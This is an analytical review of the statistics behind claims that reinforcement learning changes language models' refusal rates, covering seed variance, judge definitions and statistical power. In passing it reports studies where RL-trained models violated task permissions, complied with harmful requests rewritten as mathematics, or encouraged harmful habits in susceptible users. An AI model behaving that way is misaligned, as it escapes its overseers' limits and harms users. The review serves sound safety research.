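# Training-seed variance, evaluation noise and statistical power when measuring how reinforcement learning changes refusals

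## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning changed a model's refusals?

A large language model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with, say, fraud or harassment. Researchers measure this with a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A stated judge, either a person or more often another model, labels each response. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to improve models at mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Many papers report a difference in refusal rate before and after RL and offer an explanation for it.

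Such a difference is a fact about two particular models on one particular test. A claim about RL requires further evidence, and how much depends on the claim.

### Where RL sits in training

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not consistently answer or decline requests. The training that follows is called post-training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL for language models, divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which includes instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which can include refusals. Preference tuning uses judgements that one answer is better than another. Some developers train a scoring model on these judgements and then run RL against it, while direct preference optimisation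 (DPO) trains the model on the pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. In RLVR, a program checks the outcome, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and sets the reward.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) itemises the training data for an open model family. For the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples (4%) came from safety datasets, as did about 6% of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The RL stage used 104,869 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

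Pipelines have since grown longer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with SFT followed by seven RL stages, from mathematical reasoning to web search. It warns that the order of stages does not protect earlier gains, because "every later stage updates the same parameters", so it measures each RL stage against the checkpoint that stage started from. Its benchmark results cover reasoning, coding, instruction following, chat and agent tasks, but not refusals.

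RL can appear to make a model safer or less safe depending on which earlier checkpoint is used as the baseline. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often successive Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave harmful help on one benchmark. In the "Instruct" branch, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% after RL. The rate after DPO, the stage between SFT and RL, was higher than after either of them. The final model therefore looks far safer than the base model, slightly less safe than the SFT model, and safer than the DPO model. Only the comparison with the DPO model isolates the effect of RL, because RL began from that model. The right baseline for any claim about what RL did is the starting checkpoint, which is the model just before RL.

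### How a reward for correct answers could alter refusals

In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a checker scores each one. The training then compares each score with the average of the group. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an "advantage" of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the first kind more probable and the second kind less. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the overall objective as

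J(π) = E[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, f is 1 if answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model π₀, usually the starting checkpoint. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Many current recipes, including *Olmo 3*, drop this term.

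Nothing in this objective refers to harmful requests, and under idealised conditions training on it would leave refusals unchanged. Cho and colleagues show that the best solution re-weights the paths an answer can take, multiplying each path's original probability by a factor that grows with its chance of success. The share of safe answers to a prompt therefore stays the same if safety and success are statistically independent across those paths, and can change if they are correlated. But this assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves algebra also changes, by some unplanned amount, how the model responds to a request for help with a crime.

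One plausible route for such a spillover is that RL may teach a model to attempt every task, because a correctness checker gives "I don't know" nothing but sometimes gives a guess 1. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 items unanswered on a factual quiz, while DeepSeek-R1, its RL-trained relative, left 81. Some papers also call this kind of abstention refusal, but a change in how often a model abstains from factual questions need not carry over to harmful requests. The drop is not specific to RL either, since in the same study SFT on reasoning examples cut a 14-billion-parameter model's unanswered items from 1,136 to 102.

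Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ignore a limit when doing so helps it finish a task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested a model on tasks with restricted permissions. The base model finished safely in 72.9% of attempts, compared with 25.0% after training on task reward alone and 91.7% when the reward also penalised violations. Violating permissions during a task is, again, related to refusal but distinct from it.

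Reinforcement learning could also change refusals by accident, if it shifts a model's hidden states along a direction associated with refusing. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) summarises earlier work that found such a direction, and pushing the states along it can induce or suppress refusals.

The shift can also go the other way. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model had a composite safety score of 65.3 after DPO, 68.8 after 750 steps of RL, and 83.6 when its developers continued the run to 2,300 steps. The RL data had no safety category. The verifiable rewards may not have caused the increase, because about a fifth of the RL prompts were general chat, where a language model graded the answers and may have favoured cautious replies.

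### How a refusal rate comes about

A measured refusal rate depends on a series of choices, each of which can change the result. The experimenter first chooses the prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), built to correct the uneven coverage of earlier tests, has 440 harmful instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. The experimenter then wraps each prompt in a chat template, which adds markers and role labels to show who is speaking. Cho and colleagues used a minimal template with no system message and began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step."

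Next the model writes a response. Usually it draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. A judge labels each response, and the refusal rate is the average of the labels.

The measured refusal rate depends on how the judge defines refusal. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the harmful request, even when it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this." They count a response as a refusal if it opens with "Sure, here is my response" but offers nothing useful after that. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) instead uses a judge that grades refusal from 1 to 5, with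 3 for a response that mixes information with hesitation. Turning these grades into a percentage requires choosing a cutoff.

Some papers instead report the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives real help. The remaining responses aren't necessarily refusals, because a model can also ramble, misread the request or run out of space. Latif and colleagues encountered this problem with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that produced a final answer for only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more requests.

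### Claims about a model, a recipe and a mechanism

If the whole chain stays fixed and the refusal rate falls after RL, a paper might make any of the following claims, often several in one paragraph.

| Claim | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This trained model refuses less than its starting checkpoint | Test prompts, and responses to them |
| This recipe lowers refusals on average | Complete training runs with different seeds |
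| This mechanism inside the recipe is the cause | Complete runs in arms that differ only in the mechanism |

A training run is one complete execution of a recipe, and it yields one model. The training seed fixes the run's controlled randomness, such as the order of the data and the sampling of answers. Running the recipe again with another seed produces a somewhat different model, perhaps with a different refusal rate. Testing the first model on ten thousand prompts would describe it very precisely but tell us almost nothing about the second, so it would not test the effect of the recipe itself.

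Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with GRPO, using a reward meant to restore safety. Its unsafe rate went from 15.4% to 15.2%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.6 points. They state that their intervals measure uncertainty for fixed checkpoints, with one training seed per model. The result is therefore good evidence that this one model's unsafe rate hardly changed, but weak evidence that GRPO with such a reward has no effect in general.

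Even many runs of one recipe are not enough to support a claim about mechanism, because everything in the recipe varies together with RL. The claim also needs a second arm, a condition with its own training runs that leaves out the suspected cause and keeps the rest. Cho and colleagues compared six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT, each against its own base model. Harmful compliance fell by 3.2 points on average in the RLVR group and rose by 24.8 in the SFT group. They conclude from this that the key lever is "reward verifiability". That may be so, but the two SFT models came from other research groups, which had trained them on their own data. Much besides the kind of reward therefore differed, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

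### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model gives one response to each of 400 harmful prompts. The starting checkpoint refuses 368 of them (92%). After one RL training run, the model refuses 352 (88%), a fall of 4 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value across repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error of a share p measured on n independent prompts is then √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.36 points before RL and 1.62 points after. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.36² + 1.62²), or 2.12 points.

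A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from −8.1 to +0.1 points. It just includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is 0.059, so if the true change were zero, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

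This unpaired interval doesn't account for the fact that both models answered the same 400 prompts. Prompts that are easy for one model to refuse tend to be easy for the other. A paired comparison measures the change on each prompt, so this shared difficulty cancels out. If 20 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 4 went the other way, the net change is still 16 prompts, or 4 points, but the standard error shrinks to 1.21 points and the interval becomes −6.4 to −1.6, which excludes zero. If 32 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 16 went the other way, the interval would be −7.4 to −0.6. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "92%" and "88%".

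Power is the probability that an experiment detects a true effect of a stated size. If the true change is 4 points, the unpaired analysis would find it significant only about 47% of the time, while the paired analysis, with a standard error of 1.21, would do so about 91% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It is 5.9 points for the unpaired analysis and 3.4 for the paired one. A non-significant result from the unpaired analysis therefore does not show that refusals stayed the same.

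Both intervals account for randomness in which prompts were chosen and in the single response sampled for each. They assume that the prompts are independent, which is false when a test includes several rewordings of one request. In Miller's data, allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. The intervals also treat the template and the judge as fixed. Reported error bars may be much too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

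Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs. There was only one run, so the data can't show how much another seed would have changed the result. If, as a hypothetical example, refusal rates after this recipe varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the paired interval of −6.4 to −1.6 would widen to −8.6 to +0.6 as an estimate of the recipe's effect, and would include zero again. Even with unlimited prompts, a margin of 3.9 points either way would remain until someone trained the model again.

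## What do published before-and-after studies report, and how many training runs stand behind them?

The worked example uses an assumed value for the variation in refusal rates between training runs, because few studies have measured it. In most published comparisons of refusals before and after RL, researchers trained each model once or tested a model that another group had released. The study by Cho and colleagues is the best place to start because it draws a strong conclusion, that RLVR maintains safety, and reports enough numbers for a reader to check that conclusion for each model.

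### The evidence that RLVR maintains safety

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family of open models with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on programming. Cho and colleagues trained three of these six themselves and downloaded the rest. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were reasoning models trained with SFT.

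The models answered 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets. I-BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, supplied 1,000 of them. The rest came from I-CoNa (178 prompts about hate speech), I-PhysicalSafety (100), Q-Harm (100) and I-Controversial (40 on polarising subjects such as immigration). A small DeBERTa classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier labelled each one yes or no. The share of yes labels is a harmful compliance rate.

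The best feature of the study's design is that it compared each fine-tuned model with its own starting model on the same prompts, then pooled the differences. Before fine-tuning, the four starting models gave harmful answers to between 9.9% and 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails prompts, and comparing RLVR models with SFT models as two unpaired groups would have mixed those differences into the result. Harmful compliance fell by 0.032 after RLVR (95% interval −0.041 to −0.023) and rose by 0.2475 after SFT (0.227 to 0.267). On the 0-to-4 score, the change was −0.019 after RLVR (−0.040 to 0.006) and +0.828 after SFT.

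### The bound on safety drift

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect little change. For a given prompt, Cho and colleagues suppose that an answer follows one of a finite number of paths. Each path r has a constant chance of earning the reward, g(r), and a constant chance of being safe, s(r). At the optimum, the factor that re-weights each path is w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), followed by a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This leads to a limit on how far the share of safe answers can drift:

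|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

The covariance and the mean are taken over the paths of the starting model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero. The proof gives an equality, so the formula also predicts the direction of the drift.

In an invented example, a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and complies otherwise. Complying earns the reward half the time, and refusing never does. Under the formula with β = 0.5, refusing has a weight of 1 and complying has a weight of e, or 2.72, so the refusal rate falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.272), or 77%. With β = 0.1, the weight on complying is 148 and the refusal rate falls to 6%. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model was trained with β = 0.001. The bound therefore permits almost any change when success and safety are correlated.

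A second bound does not need the independence assumption. It limits the drift to √χ², where χ² measures how far the optimal model's path probabilities are from the starting model's. A share can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when χ² is below 1. If training moves all the probability onto paths that originally held a fraction q of it, and keeps their relative proportions, χ² equals 1/q − 1. That is below 1 only if those paths accounted for more than half of the starting model's answers.

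The theoretical case depends on treating prompts as independent. The paper argues that a well-designed verifiable reward is zero outside its own task, which would give every path on a harmful prompt the same weight. But the theory leaves out the model parameters that all prompts share, through which training could still change refusals. The theorem also describes the optimum, whereas the paper's own runs stopped early. The theory gives a reason why RLVR might leave refusals unchanged, but only the experiments can show whether it did.

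### The six models one at a time

Cho and colleagues report the rate and standard error for every model on every prompt set, so readers can separate the pooled results. The table below does this for the HarmBench judge. The paper does not report paired counts for each model, so the table's intervals treat the measurements before and after training as independent, which probably makes them somewhat too wide.

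| Starting model and training | I-BeaverTails, before → after | Change in points (95% interval) | Change over all 1,418 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO on mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.1 (−1.8 to +6.0) | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO on mathematics | 62.6% → 52.6% | −10.0 (−14.3 to −5.7) | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, REINFORCE++ on mathematics | 62.6% → 38.0% | −24.6 (−28.8 to −20.4) | −20.4 |
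| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO on code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 (−2.4 to +3.6) | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO on mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.8 (−0.4 to +6.0) | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, GRPO on mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | +5.8 (+2.9 to +8.7) | +4.0 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance on I-BeaverTails rose from 0.099 (standard error 0.009) to 0.157 (0.012). This increase of 0.058, or 59%, has a standard error of √(0.009² + 0.012²) = 0.015, so it is almost four standard errors above zero. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the rate fell from 0.626 to 0.380. This drop of 0.246 has a standard error of √(0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.021, so it is more than eleven standard errors from zero.

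The last column averages −3.3 points, which matches the published −3.2 apart from rounding. That average combines two large falls and four rises. Both falls are in models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and without them the average is +2.4 points. A standard check for this kind of disagreement is Cochran's Q, which compares the spread of several results with the spread that their standard errors predict. Q is about 170 for the I-BeaverTails column, but it would be around 5 if RLVR had the same underlying effect on all six models.

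The two falls are also the least relevant to the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model for mathematics that complied with most harmful requests before RL, so RL had few refusals to remove. The HarmBench classifier counts only answers that are unambiguous and more than minimal, so a model can score better on it by answering badly. This may have happened with REINFORCE++. That model's HarmBench rate fell by 24.6 points, but its DeBERTa score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76, and its accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test was 57.8%, below the 63.6% of its starting model. The three models that started from instruction-tuned versions refused more often before RL, and all three became more harmful on average, although for two of them the change on I-BeaverTails is within sampling error.

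The 32-billion-parameter model probably does give more harmful answers than its starting point to prompts like those in I-BeaverTails. The p-value is about 0.0001. This is the most worrying of the 30 possible comparisons between an RLVR model and its starting point in the results table, and singling it out exaggerates its significance, but multiplying the p-value by 30 to allow for that choice (a Bonferroni correction) still gives 0.003. The DeBERTa judge also shows a rise, from 1.09 to 1.35. However, the model's rate barely changed on the other four prompt sets (−2.5 to +2 points), and these results don't show whether another run of the same recipe would have the same effect.

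### What the p-values of 0.971 and 1.000 mean

Cho and colleagues support the claim that RLVR maintains safety with high p-values, 0.971 for the harmfulness score and 1.000 for the rate. They test the null hypothesis that harm did not change against the alternative that it increased, so each p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed if harm did not change. A large value means the data showed no sign of an increase, but it is not the probability that there was none.

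A test with little data rarely produces a low p-value. Suppose the true rates of harmful answers are 9.9% before training and 15.7% after, as in the 32-billion-parameter case, but the test uses only the 40 prompts of I-Controversial. The standard error of the difference is then 7.4 points, and an observed change equal to the true one gives a one-sided p-value of 0.22. Many readers would find that reassuring, even though harmful answers had become much more common.

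The p-value is 1.000 because the average rate fell, and a one-sided test for increases cannot detect a decrease. Lack of data is not the cause, since the test pooled thousands of answers. The interval of −0.041 to −0.023 excludes zero, so a two-sided test on the same data would firmly reject "no change". The interval is better evidence than the p-value and, taken at face value, rules out an average increase across these six models on prompts of this kind. It doesn't rule out an increase in any individual model, and a claim of no harm would also need a stated margin for how much harm is too little to matter.

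### Eight thousand prompts, six models

Six models and 1,418 prompts give 8,508 paired answers. The published interval extends less than 1 point either way, which is about what 8,508 independent pairs would give. But the pairs are not independent tests of RLVR, because all 1,418 answers from one model share the random variation of a single training run.

The alternative is to treat each model as one observation. The six changes in the last column have a mean of −3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.6, so the standard error of the mean is 9.6 / √6, or 3.9. With six observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −13.3 to +6.8 points, about eleven times as wide as the published one, and includes both a useful improvement and a serious loss.

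Even this is rough, because the six models are not a random sample. Two pairs share a starting model, and the six differ in size, task and algorithm. The standard deviation of 9.6 points includes the effects of those differences as well as the effect of the training seed, so it can't serve as an estimate of seed variance. The paper does not report how many training runs or seeds were used, and its results include only one model per recipe.

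The same calculation leaves the SFT result even less certain. Over all prompts, harmful compliance rose by 15.2 points in OpenThinker and by 34.3 in s1.1, although both are SFT models with the same starting point. With two observations the multiplier is 12.7, and the 95% interval for the average effect runs from −96 to +146 points. This width shows that two models provide almost no information about SFT in general, not that SFT might make models 96 points safer. The published interval of 22.7 to 26.7 points makes the estimate look very precise.

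### The supervised models as a comparison

The two SFT models came from other groups and were trained on quite different data, so adding more models would not have fixed the comparison between RLVR and SFT. OpenThinker was trained on about 114,000 examples, while s1.1 was trained on only 1,000, which its developers selected from a pool of about 59,000. Cho and colleagues list GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as the training data for their own 32-billion-parameter RLVR model.

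The two kinds of training also changed the models by different amounts. On AIME24, a math competition test with 30 problems, the starting model solved 4 and the RLVR model solved 5, while the SFT models OpenThinker and s1.1 solved 18 and 16. On MATH500, the RLVR model improved from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the SFT models scored above 91%. Training that barely changed the model's math performance had little chance of changing its refusals. The comparison may therefore reflect how much training changed each model as much as whether it used RL or SFT.

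In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison. They trained each of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families separately with GRPO and with SFT on the same three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average loss of accuracy on tasks not used in training. For the two larger models, the loss was between −0.5 and 3.4 points after GRPO, against 5.6 to 38.5 after SFT on answers from a stronger model. This is good evidence that RL disturbs other abilities less than SFT does.

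These averages are weaker support for the idea that RL preserves refusals, because only two of the five tasks in each, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, concern safety. For example, the Qwen model trained on instruction following lost 0.2 points on average, but both safety scores could have fallen by 10 points if the other three had risen by about 6.3 each. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't exclude it. The paper does not report the number of runs behind each result or give uncertainty intervals.

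### How other studies compare

Several other papers report that RL made models less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four released models trained with Absolute-Zero, a form of RLVR on code in which a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them, and is rewarded when running the code confirms the answer. The starting models were again from the Qwen2.5 family. Safety fell in all four models, whereas the code-trained model in Cho and colleagues hardly changed. The two studies used different recipes, starting models, prompts and chat templates, so their results may not conflict.

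Shao and colleagues also ran the method themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, measured safety every 10 steps, and found that it trended downward. The trend shows that the final figure was not a fluctuation at one checkpoint. It cannot replace repeated training runs, because all checkpoints in a run share a seed and the same chance events early in training.

A study's most striking result may also come from a training method other than reinforcement learning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned ones, and its most striking result is a fall in a safety score from 80% to 20%. That comparison involves distilled models, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model. For models trained with GRPO or its variants, the nearest comparable result is a toxicity score, which rose from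 17.7 to 31.4 under a neutral system prompt. A model's use of toxic wording could change without any change in its compliance with harmful requests, or the reverse.

Two studies repeated their training runs. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models in each of three simulated settings with three seeds, for a total of 99 runs. To limit computation, it used models of at most 14 billion parameters and only 600 training samples per run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests when they are rewritten as mathematics problems, and plotted each repeat run as a dot.

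| Study | Runs per arm | Prompts | Judge | Template or prompt format | Interval | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Not stated; one model per recipe | 1,418 from five sets | HarmBench classifier and DeBERTa score | Minimal, with a cue to reason step by step | 95%, over pooled prompts | Harmful compliance down 3.2 points on average, but up in four of six models |
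| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, averaged with other tasks | None named; scored as accuracy | Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels | None | Little change in the average |
| Shao and colleagues | One released model per starting model | 400, 300, about 21,300 and 160 | A different judge for each set | Qwen chat template with a system message | None | Less safe in every model |
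| Kini and colleagues | Averages over different models | About 1,200 for toxicity | Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer | Three system prompts | None with the averages | More toxic |
| *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* | One | 871 | Prometheus-2 | System prompt for a search tool | Standard error over prompts | Refusals unchanged, but fewer when a trigger forces a search |
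| Eshuijs and colleagues | Three | Messages from simulated users | GPT-4.1 mini | Three role settings | Standard deviation over seeds | Larger models less harmful in one setting and more harmful in two |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Several | StrongREJECT requests | A language model | Requests rewritten as mathematics | Dots for repeat runs, 95% for single models | Harmful compliance up from 8% to 82% |

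The two studies with repeat runs both rewarded bad behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers directly, so their rise of 74 points shows that RL can teach a model to comply, not that a model loses refusals as a side effect of learning algebra. A rise that large would be hard to mistake for seed noise, even with very few runs. Eshuijs and colleagues had another model play the user and reward answers that would please that user. Some of these simulated users were looking for an excuse to drink or smoke. The outcome was a score from 1 to 10 for how far the trained model encouraged such behaviour.

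Their analysis correctly treats each model as one observation, so each correlation between model size and harm rests on 11 observations. In a setting where the model acts as a life coach, the correlation was −0.84, meaning larger models tended to do less harm. In a setting with a general-purpose chatbot, it was +0.81. An experimenter who had tried only one setting would have drawn a confident conclusion about model size, and running three seeds would not have revealed that the direction depends on the setting. One weakness is the outcome measure, the largest gap in harm between susceptible and other users at any point in training. A maximum over many steps tends to be larger when a run is noisier, even after the paper's smoothing.

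That leaves five studies of what RL on ordinary tasks does to safety, and none reports repeat runs of the same recipe. Agreement across different models can partly make up for this. All four Absolute-Zero models became less safe. If each model were equally likely to become more or less safe, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. That is suggestive but well short of the usual 5% standard, which would require six out of six models to agree. The six RLVR models of Cho and colleagues split four to two, which is no evidence of a common direction.

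Research on how refusal works inside a model has the same gap. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier work had compared refusal mechanisms within a single run, or across models of different sizes and families, but never across multiple runs of the same data recipe.

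## How much do results differ between training runs of the same recipe?

Researchers have repeated training runs more often to study task accuracy than refusals. The available studies report standard deviations between runs ranging from under 0.5 to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model, the training and the behaviour.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

The training seed sets the starting values of the random-number generators that control data order and answer sampling. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied exactly these two sources of randomness across three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint. Many researchers train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. The seed then also sets the adapter's initial values, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026).

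Training runs with the same seed can still differ because computers round after each arithmetic operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the type of graphics processor and on how the software splits up a batch of examples. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They kept the seed and data order fixed and varied only how the software split each batch. The six settings would have given identical updates in exact arithmetic, but the share of puzzles solved ranged from 32.7% to 46.3%, and the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. Five exact repeats of one setting matched bit for bit.

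Timing can also make runs differ. Some RL systems generate answers on one group of machines while another group updates the model, so network delays and machine load determine which version of the model produced each answer. The seed does not control these factors, and it usually does not control which data the researchers collected.

Reusing a seed on different equipment can therefore change the results nearly as much as choosing a new seed, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows for pretraining. The researchers gave many 1-billion-parameter base models the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. Across prompts, the failure rates of models built on the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985, compared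 with 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds. Repeating one pretraining run from its original seed gave a correlation of 0.844, so the repeat differed nearly as much as a run with a new seed.

### How small differences grow

In supervised fine-tuning, every run learns from the same example answers, which pull the runs towards similar behaviour. In RL, the model learns from answers it has just written. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of that answer may differ and earn a different reward. This changes the update and therefore what the model writes at the next step, so two runs that began alike end up training on different data.

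Runs can diverge late in training as well as early. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness of later sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rate of admitting failure ranged from 11% to 88% across the continuations. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points.

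Chance has the most influence when successes are rare. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems with GRPO. Given only the question, the model answered 0.23% of problems correctly before training. Each training step used 256 answers, so early steps would have averaged about 0.6 correct answers, and more than half of them would have had none. After 80 steps, one of two runs solved 8.9% of the test problems and the other solved 1.3%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model started at 18.3%, and pairs of runs ended only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points apart.

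### Repeated runs that measured refusals

The most direct evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, for five epochs per run. They then gave every resulting model the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and used the benchmark's own judge to label the responses.

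Fine-tuning substantially raised harmful compliance in all four combinations, so seed noise did not cast doubt on the main conclusion, but the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

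That figure includes some random variation from sampling, because each model gave one randomly sampled response per prompt. The choice of prompts adds nothing to the spread, since all five models answered the same ones. Sampling contributes a standard deviation of at most √(0.775 × 0.225 / 440), or 2.0 points, and removing it leaves at least 3.3 points. The estimate is still likely to be high for fine-tuning in general, because it comes from the widest gap among many combinations of model, data and training length.

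*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports a smaller figure from a larger experiment. It covers 150 models, made from 25 pretraining data sets with three pretraining runs each and two post-training seeds per run. Post-training used SFT and DPO but no RL, and the post-training seed determined only the order of the examples. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, so there was very little sampling noise in its overall rate of failing to refuse. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%.

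In the study, the typical distance between one model and the average for its pretraining data was 3.44 points. If the post-training seed accounts for 19/51 of the variance behind that distance, the standard deviation due to the seed is 3.44 × √(19/51), or about 2.1 points. This conversion is rough because the researchers corrected the variance shares for judge errors but not the 3.44 points. The 2.1-point figure is the relevant one for a before-and-after comparison, because every run starts from the same checkpoint. A claim that also covers pretraining data requires the full 3.44 points.

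*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes that trained Qwen3-8B by self-distillation, again without a reward for correct outcomes. Across 12 passes through the data, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 4.1 for refusals of political prompts. It was 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that look dangerous. Two seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but these gaps are of the same order as the other results.

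### Repeated runs that measured accuracy

Several GRPO studies found very little variation in accuracy between runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics three times. The runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Li Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the correct part of a computer screen. Their three runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark.

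Part of this stability comes from averaging. In Shan and colleagues' runs, scores on one competition test, AIME 2024, ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%, three times the range of the average. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two runs of one RL recipe that differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Results on individual questions can also change while the average stays stable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much older language model, with five seeds. Its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions barely changed, but any two of the five models disagreed on about 5% of them.

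Kirouane and Petrocheilos found much larger differences after supervised fine-tuning. They taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training data sets and recipes. They then trained one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was wider than any data or recipe effect they had measured up to then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

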